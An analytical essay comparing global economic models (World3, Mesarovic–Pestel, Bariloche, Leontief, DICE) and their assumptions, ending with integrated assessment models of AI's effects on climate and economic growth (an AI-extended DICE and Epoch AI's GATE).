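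The modeller Jennifer Robinson, quoted in *Major Global Modeling Studies*, found so many assumptions in the model that "one is hard put to evaluate the reasonableness of the total picture". Her criticism is fair and is a reason for caution about the investment figures, which depend on thousands of estimated recipes. It matters less for the finding about the UN's growth targets, which anyone can check with simple arithmetic on two growth rates.

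Fontela Montes also observed that the UN documents played down the pessimistic scenario A. Most of the detailed results in the published study come from scenario X, which she calls normative because it corresponds to the UN's objectives. World3's reference run, by contrast, continued past trends. UN officials had helped to choose the scenarios. Fontela Montes, who was on the expert group that discussed the study before its release, thought that a UN report could not openly state that poor countries would need massive transfers of capital.

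Readers therefore got a more optimistic picture than the model runs supported. The New York Times put the study on its front page, and magazine articles reported that it had discredited *The Limits to Growth*. Petri replied that the model "cannot settle, and was not designed to settle" that debate, because it projected only 25 years ahead. He was right about the model, but the study had invited the comparison by stating that there were no insurmountable physical barriers in the twentieth century. Newspapers could easily quote that sentence without the time limit.

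Carter went further and wrote that people had misused the model to prove that policies were good or bad without stating their assumptions. She thought models were useful when they showed what follows from explicit assumptions, and she did not claim that modellers are strictly objective. In the next version, she and her colleagues at Brandeis let prices influence trade and the choice of inputs. They dropped the pollution accounts for lack of good data, although pollution was one of the main things the Dutch government had paid to learn about.

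## The four models put to the same question

Could the poor regions have escaped poverty by about 2000, and what stood in their way? The four answers are hard to compare, partly because the teams measured poverty differently. The Bariloche team counted calories, houses and school places. Leontief's team used the ratio of average incomes between rich and poor regions, and Mesarovic and Pestel looked at both hunger and income ratios. World3 did not divide the world into regions, so it had no separate measure of poverty in the poor ones.

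The World3 team thought that the world could give everybody enough, but only if population and industry soon stopped growing. Mesarovic and Pestel expected poverty to last well beyond 2000, mainly because South Asia would run short of food and rich countries would delay their aid. The Bariloche team thought that Latin America could give everybody enough by 1992, Africa by 2008, and Asia by 2020 if its harvests improved, provided that each region shared its income equally. Leontief's team found that poor countries could narrow the income gap by 2000 but not close it, and even that would take very high investment and new rules for trade and lending.

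| | World3 | Mesarovic–Pestel | Bariloche | Leontief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | 1 | 10 | 4 | 15 |
| Last year | 2100 | 2025 | 2060 | 2000 |
| Natural resources | One finite stock | Oil can run out; substitutes cost more | Left out, except farmland | Mining costs rise, but nothing runs out |
| Trade | None | Between regions, with limits on debt | Each region's deficit disappears by assumption | Through a world pool |
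| Maximized or fixed | Nothing maximized; past trends continue | Nothing maximized; the user fixes the scenario | Life expectancy maximized; investment capped | Either income growth or foreign payments fixed |
| Main obstacle | Growth on a finite planet | Regional food shortages and delay | Inequality | Institutions, investment and foreign payments |
| Remedy | Stop the growth of population and industry | Early aid and "organic growth" | A new, egalitarian society | High investment and a new economic order |

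Several of the remedies follow from the rows above them. World3 had a single region, so its team could not test aid. The two teams that set an absolute limit on fuel or minerals found shortages, and the other two did not.

### One model made to imitate the others

In *World Models* (1985), Hughes, a political scientist from the Mesarovic–Pestel team, tested how far such assumptions explain the disagreement. He built a new model, International Futures, and changed its assumptions to match the outlook behind each of the older models. Every run covers 1980 to 2025.

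| Run | What Hughes assumed | Income ratio in 2025 (12.6 in 1980) | Deaths from starvation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Middling estimates | 12.5 | 16 million |
| Like Leontief's | Food and energy shortages do not slow the economy; poor countries save more and borrow freely | 5.8 | None |
| Like Bariloche's | Much more equal incomes, better export prices, less military spending, more saving | 7.2 | None |
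| Like World3's | Less oil and gas, slower progress in farming, tighter credit | 10.6 | 2.27 billion |

A reader of these runs could recommend easier credit, redistribution or an end to growth, depending on the assumptions. The World3-like run also shows a weakness in the UN's measure. Income per person in Asia falls from $270 to $110, yet the ratio improves because incomes in the rich regions collapse too.

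Hughes chose the changes himself, knowing what the older models had found, so the match is weaker evidence than a blind test would be. He claimed only that the results moved in the expected directions. He also warned that his model might exaggerate the gains from cutting military spending, perhaps because of his own bias.

He found that the older teams also chose figures that followed their outlook. The Bariloche team assumed that clearing new farmland would never cost more than $6,000 a hectare, while the World3 team let the cost rise to $100,000. To double harvests per hectare, farmers needed about 1.5 times as much fertiliser in the Bariloche model and less than four times as much in Leontief's. In World3 they needed six times as much of all farm inputs. Each team could cite experts for its figures.

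Experience can settle some of these uncertain facts. World cereal yields doubled between 1970 and 2010, while fertiliser use rose about two and a half times. That is closer to the assumptions of Leontief and Bariloche than to World3's, although farmers also used more machinery and irrigation.

### What happened

World3, Mesarovic–Pestel and Bariloche all came close to the actual world population in 2000. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy* (1982) lists projections of 6.0 billion for World3 and 6.4 billion for the other two. The UN now estimates that the population was between 6.1 and 6.2 billion. Population was an easy test, because most of the women who would have children before 2000 had already been born.

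The models were less accurate for later years. In World3's standard run, population reaches 7.0 billion in 2025 and then falls. In the Mesarovic–Pestel run, it levels off just below 7 billion by 2015, with many deaths from starvation in South Asia. The Bariloche standard run has 11 billion people by 2040. The actual population was about 8.2 billion in 2025, and the UN expects a little over 9 billion in 2040. The mass starvation in the Mesarovic–Pestel run did not happen, and birth rates in Asia fell much faster than the Bariloche equations implied, even without the new society that model proposed.

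World life expectancy has also risen, from about 56 years in 1970 to about 73. It is now about 75 in Asia and 64 in Africa.

*Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026), a World Health Organization summary of a UN report, puts the number of hungry people in 2025 at 645 million, or 7.8% of the world's population. Mesarovic and Pestel had projected that by 2025 demand for food in South and South-East Asia, which they treated as one region, would be more than twice the supply. That region has about 2.7 billion people, and all of Asia had 292 million hungry people, so at most 11% of the region went hungry. But according to Manab Zamin's *ক্ষুধার থাবায় বিপর্যস্ত পাকিস্তান, দক্ষিণ এশিয়ায় সবচেয়ে করুণ দশা* (2026), a Bangladeshi newspaper's account of this year's Global Hunger Index, progress in South Asia has largely stalled, and Pakistan and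 Afghanistan have done worse since 2018.

The Bariloche team expected Asia to have more trouble feeding its people than Africa would. According to the WHO, 20% of Africans and about 6% of Asians were hungry in 2025. These figures show that the team was wrong to see Asia's shortage of farmland as the greater danger. They don't refute its claim about what an equal society could achieve, because neither region adopted the policies in the team's model runs.

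Fontela Montes compared the incomes in Leontief's scenarios with actual incomes, using data that mostly end in 1997. Scenario A required poor countries to balance their foreign payments, and scenario X fixed their growth at a rate that would narrow the income gap with rich countries.

| 1970–2000 | Scenario A | Scenario X | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of total output, rich countries | 3.9% a year | 4.0% | 2.5% |
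| Growth of total output, poor countries | 5.4% a year | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Income ratio in 2000 (12 in 1970) | 11.2, or about 12 | 7.7 | 12.3 |

Scenario A got the ratio nearly right because both of its growth rates were too high by almost the same amount. Fontela Montes thought that nobody writing in the mid-1970s, after two decades of exceptional growth, could have imagined such a slowdown. He said that all the early world models made errors because they did not represent how prices and technology change each other. For example, Hughes notes that Leontief's team projected that the world would use 5.2 times as much petroleum in 2000 as in 1970. The world actually used about 1.7 times as much, partly because growth was slower and partly because higher prices encouraged people to save oil.

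The observed ratio of 12.3 uses the exchange rates of 1987. At current exchange rates it was 14.7, and after adjusting for what money buys in each country it was 5.4. The adjusted figure is the better guide to how people live, but exchange rates matter more to a government that has to repay a foreign loan.

The gap has narrowed since then. By World Bank figures, average income in high-income countries in 2023 was roughly eight times that of all other countries together, at current exchange rates. The country groups differ from Leontief's, but the ratio is close to the one scenario X set for 2000. Much of the change came from China, whose economy grew by nearly 10% a year from 1980 to 2010. The Bariloche team had judged growth of 10 to 12% a year impossible for the poor regions.

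China's path matches none of the four remedies. It invested more than a third of its output for most of the period, as in scenario X, but from the mid-1990s it exported more than it imported, so it did not need scenario X's foreign loans. Its incomes were unusually equal at the start and became more unequal as it grew. The Bariloche model could not have produced this path, because its team had capped investment at 25% of output and ruled out compulsory birth control, whereas China limited most urban couples to one child.

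The modellers misjudged, or could not have known about, the growth of China, the fall in Asian births and the demand for oil. Other disagreements remain open because nobody tried the policy. Rich countries never gave aid on the scale that Mesarovic and Pestel costed, so their estimate of the cost of delay is untested, and no region built the Bariloche society. World3 is also largely untested, because most of the decline it projects is still in the future. The record also cannot settle whether it was right to ask one generation of Chinese parents to consume less, and to have fewer children than many of them wanted, for the benefit of the next.

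### The modellers take stock

In October 1978 the modellers met to compare their work at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna. Scientific organisations from East and West had founded the institute in 1972. Representatives of seven global models, including these four, had answered a questionnaire drawn from more than 200 suggested questions. Other specialists, most from outside the modelling teams, assessed the answers.

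In *Groping in the dark*, Meadows and colleagues list the conclusions about the world that they believed all the modellers would accept. They knew of no physical or technical reason why everybody's basic needs could not be met; the causes of want were social and political. But population and physical capital could not grow forever on a finite planet, and nobody had reliable information on how much more growth the environment could bear. The list combines the main claims of the Bariloche and World3 teams, which are compatible because Bariloche's is about needs and World3's is about endless growth.

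The list also predicts that continuing existing policies would widen the gap between rich and poor and bring "worsening economic conditions for most people". Most people have since become richer and live longer. A defender could answer that policies changed, above all in China, and according to the list, existing trends were unlikely to continue anyway, but this defence makes the prediction almost impossible to refute.

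The agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among seven separate studies would be. The three editors drew up the list, and two of them had worked on World3 and the Mesarovic–Pestel model. The core teams had 11 members from engineering and computer science and 11 economists, but only three other social scientists. These were an education specialist on the Bariloche team and two political scientists on the Mesarovic–Pestel team, neither of whom worked as a political scientist there.

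The modellers agreed that every model is both normative and descriptive, much as Herrera had argued, since even a design for a better society implies a view of what is wrong with the present one. They also agreed that modellers should state their biases. The editors tried this by writing down one another's biases, and they discovered another while drafting the book. They had complained that economists were narrowing the field, but noticed how partial this sounded, so they added a paragraph praising the economists' rigour and invited readers to choose.

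The disagreements were about method, size and time horizon. Some modellers thought nobody could see more than five to twenty years ahead. Others thought fifty to a hundred years was reasonable, and necessary for slow-moving things such as population. Meadows and her co-editors explained much of this by what each side wanted to know, since a general trend can be predicted further ahead than an exact figure. Critics of large models said the errors in them were impossible to find, while critics of small models said such models gave clear but wrong advice. The Dutch modeller Onno Rademaker put the disagreement over size down to taste: "Some people love simple models. Others love complicated models."

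Method mattered more, and the editors considered it one of the best predictors of a model's results. But Hughes later got very different futures from a single model by changing its assumptions, which suggests that method affects results largely by steering modellers towards some assumptions and away from others. An input-output modeller, for instance, looks for tables of purchases between industries and is unlikely to guess at how pollution shortens lives.

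All the modellers admitted that they had treated social and political forces poorly. One explained that the team had left them out for fear that "all you guys would laugh at us". Paul Neurath, a sociologist who attended as an observer, was amazed that people could discuss such political work in such unpolitical terms.

To improve testing, the participants suggested appointing a resident critic whom the project could not fire. They also wanted teams to run tests in both directions, so a team that tried faster technical progress would also have to try slower progress. Roger Levien, the institute's director, noticed that nobody at the conference had announced plans to build another model of this kind. Many of the teams had already turned to smaller problems and shorter time horizons.

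## DICE: discounting and welfare weights, from climate to AI

Around 1990 William Nordhaus, the critic of World2, built a smaller model focused only on climate change, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE). It has become the most widely used climate IAM. The United States and other governments have used it to calculate the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide.

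### How DICE chooses a path

*Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the current version of DICE. Like World3, DICE treats the world as one region. Capital and labour produce a single good, production causes emissions, and emissions warm the planet. Warming of 3 °C destroys 3.1% of output, and warming of 4.5 °C destroys 7.0%. About half of the 3.1% comes from published estimates, 1 percentage point comes from a study of tipping points, and the remaining 0.5 points are the modellers' own allowance for harms that nobody has measured well. Population and technical progress are exogenous.

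Unlike World3, DICE searches for the best path. In steps of five years, an imaginary planner decides how much the world invests and how far it cuts emissions, so as to maximize

W = sum over all years t of L(t) × u(c(t)) / (1 + ρ)^t

where L is population, c is consumption per person and u is the wellbeing that a person gets from it. The formula for wellbeing is u = c^(1−η)/(1−η), or the logarithm of c when η is 1. Barrage and Nordhaus call ρ and η the "two central normative parameters".

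Together with growth, they determine the discount rate. An extra unit of consumption adds c^(−η) to a person's wellbeing, so it adds less for a richer person. If consumption grows at a rate g, people t years from now are e^(gt) times as rich, and an extra unit adds only e^(−ηgt) times as much to their wellbeing as it would now. Impatience marks it down by a further e^(−ρt). Multiplying the two gives e^(−(ρ+ηg)t), so the yearly discount rate on goods is

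r = ρ + ηg

The first term, ρ, is a value judgement about how much less a person's wellbeing counts if that person lives later. At zero, all generations count equally. The second term is η times the growth rate g, where η expresses aversion to inequality between generations and g is an uncertain fact. With η at 1, a unit of consumption counts half as much if it goes to somebody twice as rich, and with η at 2 it counts a quarter as much.

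### Stern against Nordhaus

In 2006 the British government published a review of the economics of climate change by Nicholas Stern, the head of its economic service. The Stern Review estimated that doing nothing would cost at least 5% of world output a year, "now and forever", and perhaps 20%. It called for immediate deep cuts in emissions, whereas the best policy in most economic models was modest cuts that became stricter over time. The review's discount rate was much lower than those in traditional climate models, as *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains.

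| | ρ | η | g | r | Value today of 1,000 units of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 247 |
| Close to Nordhaus's 2007 values | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 4 |

Preventing the damage is worth giving up 247 units now on Stern's figures, but only 4 on Nordhaus's. The difference in impatience (ρ) accounts for 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between their discount rates. If Nordhaus had used Stern's ρ and kept everything else the same, preventing the damage would still have been worth only about 17 units today.

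Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, ran DICE three times to find out what drove Stern's advice. In his standard version, with ρ starting at 3% and η at 1, the best carbon price for 2005 was $17 per ton of carbon. Changing ρ to Stern's 0.1% raised it to $159. He then kept ρ at 0.1% but raised η to 2.25, so that the modelled economy again matched actual interest rates and saving, and the price fell to $20. A reader can accept Stern's view that all generations count equally and still get a carbon price close to Nordhaus's. The advice depends on r as a whole, and on whether r has to match the return investors actually earn.

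Nordhaus thought that it does, and his best argument is that the money could be invested elsewhere. Four units invested at 5.5% grow to about 1,000 in a century, so spending 247 units to prevent 1,000 units of damage a century from now is a poor bargain even for the people who would suffer the damage. He added that Stern's values, applied consistently, would require the world to cut its consumption by about 14% and nearly double its net saving to benefit people who would be far richer. By the review's own forecast, consumption per person would rise from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200, or to $81,000 with severe climate damage.

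The argument about alternatives works only if someone makes the investment, leaves it untouched for a century and then gives it to the people warming has hurt. No government has set up such a fund. Market rates also reflect the choices of living people with money to save. Michl concluded in *Discounting Nordhaus* that basing ethics on those rates amounts to giving the planner the preferences of the owners of capital. *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review* (2007) takes the milder view that market returns are relevant but have limited moral authority.

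The case for a low ρ is that people may be impatient about their own lives but have no right to discount somebody else's. Economists who use DICE repeat this argument, for example in *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*. Stern kept ρ slightly above zero only to allow for the chance of extinction. Nordhaus replied that other ethical views are possible. For example, a planner who cared most about the poorest generation would consume more now, because the present generation is probably the poorest. He was right that Stern's ethics are not the only respectable kind, but neither are the ethics implicit in a market rate.

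Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's formal analysis but thought economists were much less sure of the right discount rate than they admitted. This uncertainty favours the low rate. If 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely to be right, the damage is worth on average about 125 today, which corresponds to a rate of 2.1%, below the midpoint of 3.45%.

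Nordhaus has since moved some way towards Stern's advice, but the 2023 version of DICE still derives its discount rate from markets rather than from Stern's ethics. It adds half of a 5% risk premium to a safe return of 2%, which gives 4.5% in the near term and less later. Its best policy allows 2.6 °C of warming by 2100, against 3.6 °C under current policies. Its carbon price for 2020 is $50 per ton of carbon dioxide. The 2006 version's price for 2005 was $17 per ton of carbon, equivalent to less than $5 per ton of carbon dioxide. The price rose partly because the modellers have almost doubled their estimate of damages since 2016. The social cost of carbon still depends heavily on the discount rate. It is $32 at a constant rate of 5%, $87 at 3%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%. At the 2% rate, limiting warming to 2 °C passes the cost-benefit test.

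In 2022, Stern, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor rejected the method of such models for risks of this size. Nordhaus had suggested in 2006 that anyone who wanted to stop dangerous warming should openly set a limit on it, instead of choosing a discount rate low enough to produce one. Stern and Nordhaus are closer on this point than their discount rates suggest.

### Negishi weights

Nordhaus also built a regional version of DICE, called RICE, which has a difficulty that doesn't show up in a one-region model. If a rich region consumes $50,000 per person and a poor one $2,500, then with η at 1 an extra dollar adds twenty times as much wellbeing in the poor region. A program that maximizes total wellbeing would therefore set a carbon price and also move money from the rich region to the poor one until their incomes were equal.

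To prevent this, modellers use Negishi weights, which multiply each region's wellbeing by c^η. In the example, the rich region gets twenty times the weight of the poor one. This cancels the difference, so a dollar counts the same everywhere and the program gains nothing by moving money between regions. In effect, the weights treat the existing distribution of income as optimal. Modellers use them because they want advice about emissions, governments will not equalise the world's incomes, and a climate model that mainly recommended foreign aid would not help anyone choose a carbon price.

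Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, objected that this is a crucial ethical assumption and "virtually unknown to most model users". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short post about her work, answers the practical argument by saying that even if redistribution is impossible, a government can still give each person's wellbeing equal weight when it judges the policies that are possible. This seems right, because climate policy itself distributes costs. If a poor region spends a dollar on cutting emissions, Negishi weights count that dollar the same as one spent by a rich region. Equal weights would count it twenty times as much and would have rich regions do more of the cutting.

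Negishi weights are also hard to reconcile with how the models treat future generations. DICE and RICE count a loss to our descendants for less because they will be richer. Negishi weights remove that adjustment between rich and poor people alive at the same time. If a dollar matters less to richer people, that should be true of people alive today as well as future generations.

Changing how a model counts rich and poor people can change how far it recommends cutting emissions, as well as who should pay. Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (*Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, 2015) divided the regions of RICE into income groups. When future damage fell mainly on the poor, much larger cuts in emissions were optimal. Yet economists have studied regional weights far less than discount rates, as *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) points out.

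In 1997 the climatologist Stephen Schneider asked, in the title of an article, whether models like DICE were a transparent tool for policy making or an opaque screen hiding value-laden assumptions. DICE is mostly transparent about the discount rate, because anyone can change ρ and see the result. Nordhaus could test Stern's values in DICE, but he found the Stern Review's own model almost impossible for outsiders to follow. Negishi weights are closer to a screen, because users can't object to them without knowing they exist. Schneider and Kuntz-Duriseti (2001), in *Integrated assessment models of climate change*, asked modellers to be equally open about how they handle climate surprises and damages.

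### Adding AI to DICE

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI sector to the 2023 version of DICE. The planner now also decides how much to invest in AI, which affects the modelled world in three ways.

AI speeds up economic growth by raising productivity and by automating tasks, which shifts income from labour to capital. It raises emissions because data centres use a lot of energy and a bigger economy emits more, but it lowers them by helping industry and households save energy. It also reduces climate damage, for example through better flood warnings. The modellers assumed that unlimited AI could remove 42% of the damage and that half of this reduction would come by 2050.

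Because AI's effect on productivity is uncertain, Ye and colleagues calibrated two versions. In the cautious one, AI resembles earlier information and communication technology (ICT) and raises productivity by a total of 0.265% by 2030, half of the economist Daron Acemoglu's central ten-year estimate. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution. They had little direct evidence for this version, so they chose parameters that roughly double growth, as they estimate three earlier industrial revolutions did. The third of these was the digital revolution after 1970, so both versions draw on the history of computers and telecommunications.

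Both versions assume that AI technology improves no faster than labour productivity elsewhere, although it has recently improved much faster. GATE, another IAM, models task automation in more detail.

| | No AI | ICT-like AI | Industrial-revolution-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100 under weak climate policy (billion tons) | 62 | 76 | 111 |
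| Highest warming this century, weak policy | 3.4 °C | 3.5 °C | 4.2 °C |
| Highest warming this century, optimal carbon price | 2.6 °C | 2.8 °C | 3.3 °C |
| Highest warming this century, 2 °C limit | 2.0 °C | 2.0 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Social cost of carbon in 2050, 2 °C limit | $222 | $226 | $677 |

The title describes the results under weak climate policy, in which the world carbon price starts at $6 a ton and rises by 2.5% a year. If governments enforce a 2 °C limit, AI cannot add to the warming, but dramatic AI triples the social cost of carbon in 2050. The limit also makes AI a better investment, because less warming leaves a richer economy for AI to improve. In the dramatic version, the best share of output to invest in AI in 2100 is 12.7% under the limit, compared with 5.1% under weak policy.

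The title's claim depends even more on the assumption that, however much AI the world builds, the energy it helps others to save can never reduce emissions by more than 10%. Ye and colleagues calculated that this reduction would have to reach about 28% in the modest version, and 90% in the dramatic one, to stop AI adding to emissions. They judged this very hard to achieve, and probably unrealistic for dramatic AI.

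The verdict looks safe for dramatic AI but less so for modest AI, because the paper's literature survey includes an estimate of 24% and its sensitivity tests stopped at 20%. A saving of 28% by 2100 requires emissions per unit of output to fall by only about 0.4% a year more than they otherwise would. DICE already assumes an initial fall of 1.5% a year.

The cap resembles World3's one-off improvements in recycling and pollution control, which growth overwhelmed. In the AI model, AI makes research across the economy more productive, but the cost of clean energy still falls at an exogenous rate. Letting AI speed up clean energy research too could reverse the conclusion in the paper's title, at least for modest AI. Whether AI will do so is an uncertain question of fact, and evidence on it should accumulate quickly.

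In the model, AI can worsen climate change and still leave people better off. Under weak policy, climate losses cancel about a fifth of the gains from modest AI and a quarter of those from dramatic AI. This result depends on the damage estimate. In a test where warming slows economic growth, modest AI brings gains equivalent to 14.7% of consumption and climate losses of 15.6%, so the world would be better off without it unless governments acted on emissions. With an optimal carbon price, the losses shrink to 8% of the gains.

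The estimated value of AI depends heavily on the discount rate. The study's main runs use the average recommendation of surveyed economists, ρ = 1.1% and η = 1.35. With Stern's values, the gains rise from 7.6% of consumption to 47% for modest AI, and from 87% to more than 900% for dramatic AI. The same concern for future people that justifies a high carbon price also justifies investing far more in AI, at least in a model where AI's only side effect is carbon emissions.

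Faster growth also raises the discount rate. With these values of ρ and η, growth of 1.8% gives r = 3.5%, and growth of 4.1% gives 6.6%. Along with better adaptation, this probably helps explain why the best carbon price for 2025 is $36 a ton with dramatic AI and $69 without AI, although the world with dramatic AI warms more. In the model, people so much richer can bear the damage more easily. But the model has only one representative household, which does all the work and owns all the machines. That household loses nothing when AI shifts income from wages to capital, and the model cannot show whether the people who suffer the damage are the ones who got rich.

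## GATE: an integrated assessment model of AI automation

Ye and colleagues assumed how much AI would raise productivity and added that increase to a climate model. GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) instead computes AI's progress from how much the world spends on it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, released the model in March 2025, along with a website where anyone could change its assumptions. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) set out the equations in *GATE*.

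With GATE's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, and the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output. Epoch AI does not believe the growth figure, but it treats the investment figure as some evidence that the world is spending too little on AI.

### From investment to growth and back

Every year an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital such as factories and houses, AI chips, and research into better chips and software. Computing power depends on both the chips and the software, since a better algorithm gets the same result from fewer operations. GATE multiplies them:

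C = Q × S

C is "effective compute", Q is the number of arithmetic operations the world's chips can perform in a year, and S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025.

Buying chips in a hurry is expensive, because new chip factories take years to build. If the planner adds a fraction x to the world's stock of chips in one year, the cost is

cost = Q/(χaH) × [(1 + ax)^χ − 1]

H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware buys. The constants a (2 years) and χ (4) set the penalty for expanding the stock quickly. With these values, adding 10% to the stock costs about a third more than the list price, and doubling it within a year costs ten times the list price. About 30% of the chips wear out each year.

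Research improves software at the rate

growth of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

where R is yearly research spending and θ is a constant fitted to recent progress. The exponent φ makes ideas harder to find as software improves. Because λ is only 0.14, a hundred times as much spending does not quite double the pace. Chips improve by a similar equation. Progress in both slows as they approach a ceiling, which Erdil and colleagues set at 100,000 times today's efficiency for chips and 10,000 times for software.

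Computing power then determines how many of the economy's tasks AI can do. The model ranks all tasks, physical as well as mental, from easiest to hardest. At the start AI can do 10% of them. It can do all of them once effective training compute reaches 10^36.5 operations, an estimate the researcher Ajeya Cotra derived in 2020 partly from the computing power of the human brain. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. Letting a trained AI system reason for longer can make up part of the difference, so the training run has to grow about 200 million-fold. AI's share of tasks stays at 10% until the run is roughly 200 times as large as in early 2025, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each further tenfold increase.

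The planner uses the remaining computing power to run "digital workers". At early 2025 prices, one for the easiest task needs a tenth of a cent's worth of chips, and one for the hardest needs about $1 million worth. Human and digital workers together produce the economy's output:

T = (average over all tasks of Ti^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Ti is the number of workers of both kinds on task i, T is the economy's total labour input, K is ordinary capital and A is a constant. The default ρ of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the tasks that only people can do limit how much the other tasks can add to output.

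Higher output gives the planner more to invest, and the cycle starts again. In ordinary growth models the number of people limits the supply of labour, but in GATE labour can grow as fast as the world can make chips and improve software. This produces the very high growth rates.

### The default run and the real economy

Potlogea and Ho report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that growth exceeds 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when it can do between 50% and 70%. In Epoch AI's launch post (2025), also titled *GATE*, growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, and AI can do most tasks within two decades.

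Other forecasts are far lower. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists two from 2023. Economists at Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected it to add 2.8.

The world economy is still growing at about its usual 3% a year, so growth would have to rise almost eightfold at once to reach 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that figure extremely unlikely. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, discussing the model on their podcast in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), put the odds at about one in a thousand. Benzell observed that a 23% average would have to include people who mine ore by hand, and he thought the easiest way to achieve it would be to destroy much of the economy in 2026 and then rebuild it.

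Actual investment is just as far from the default run. Erdil and colleagues put the big AI firms' spending in 2024 at about $200 billion. Even if that has grown fivefold since, it is only 4% of the default run's $25 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. More than 600 companies would have to spend at that rate to match the planner's investment.

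The planner pays a large premium for speed. With the default starting values, spending $25 trillion on chips instead of $200 billion buys only about four times as many. The planner accepts this because, in the model, full automation is certain to happen and to be good.

A growth rate of 3% in 2027 would not refute GATE's production equations, because nobody invested what the model's planner would have. It would show that the planner's choices are a poor prediction of what governments and companies do. Epoch AI makes a similar point in its documentation. It calls the results conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and explains that early investment in the model differs from today's because the program searches for the best allocation. Like GATE, the Bariloche model computed what a united society could do if it pursued a single goal.

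### Which assumptions move the headline

GATE has about forty settings. Epoch AI considers four of them most important: the compute needed for full automation, the range of compute over which automation happens, and the returns to research on chips and on software. Epoch AI has promised a sensitivity analysis since the launch, but the documentation still describes it as a future plan. The published evidence on how the settings affect the results comes from a few runs by Potlogea and Ho and from Benzell and Fradkin's experiments on the website.

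| Change to the default settings | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 23% growth in 2027; AI investment starts at 24% of world output |
| Automation happens over the last 40% of the way to full automation, instead of the last 55% | The surge in growth comes in 2028 |
| The most pessimistic settings that Benzell could enter | 10% growth around 2030 |
| Investors see only a tenth of their research spending as effective | Initial AI investment hardly changes |
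| The same, and investors see a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks | AI investment starts at about 15% of world output |
| Both of these, and no worker ever changes task | 12% growth when AI can do 40% of tasks |

The compute needed for full automation is the most uncertain number in the model. Epoch AI's range runs from 10^33 to 10^41 operations, a factor of 100 million. But Epoch AI estimates that, on current trends, training compute grows 100,000-fold in a decade, which would cover the whole range in 16 years. As with the metals in *The Limits to Growth*, exponential growth means that a huge error in the quantity makes only a modest difference to the date. Benzell and Fradkin put full automation in the default run at 2035 or 2040. With the highest compute requirement, full automation moves to the second half of the century.

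Substitution between tasks matters more for how much growth AI brings before it can do everything. If AI supplied unlimited labour for half of all tasks and everybody moved to the other half, the economy's labour input would rise 5.8-fold with the default ρ and 2.3-fold with −5, the lowest value in Epoch AI's range. Potlogea and Ho found that much stricter bottlenecks usually do not prevent a large acceleration within the first five years. Benzell doubts that one number can describe the whole economy, since it has to cover both trimming hedges and driving buses. He recommends low values because a few tasks that nothing can replace would limit growth the most.

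Epoch AI gives two inconsistent figures for the returns to software research. The return, λ/φ, is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research spending. The documentation gives 1.25, but the default exponents in the technical paper, λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32, give 0.44. The figures differ because Erdil and colleagues reduced λ to allow for the rising price of research but left φ unchanged. The difference matters because, according to Epoch AI, progress can accelerate without limit if the return stays above 1 but slows down if it is below 1. Epoch AI also considers the return to software research one of the model's four most important settings.

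Frictions reduce the planner's investment by about a third, but it is still many times the actual figure. When the option for doubtful investors is on, doubt delays investment but is never justified, because the program treats the highest share of automation that investors consider possible as the true one. If they think that AI may stop at 30% of tasks or may reach 100%, automation in the model always reaches 100%. A user can cap automation at 80% only by making investors certain of the cap.

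Benzell complained that he could find no settings without a takeoff. The website's settings appear to have excluded an economy in which AI adds one or two percentage points to growth, as many economists expect. All of these disagreements are about uncertain facts, and better evidence could narrow them.

GATE's reference run leaves all three frictions switched off, so investors are certain, workers change jobs instantly and whoever pays for research takes account of all its benefits. Potlogea and Ho explain that adding bottlenecks until the results look sensible risks forcing the model towards a desired answer. That is a fair worry, but leaving them out also pushes the answer in one direction. GATE's reference run shows explosive growth with the frictions left as options, much as World3's showed collapse with recycling left as an option.

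### One household, five per cent

The planner maximizes the wellbeing of one average household, using nearly the same formula as DICE. The value of η, 1.45, is close to the 1.35 that Ye and colleagues used. But the rate of impatience is 5% a year, compared with 1.1% in their study and 0.1% in the Stern Review. At 5%, the wellbeing of somebody alive in 30 years counts less than a quarter as much as that of somebody alive now.

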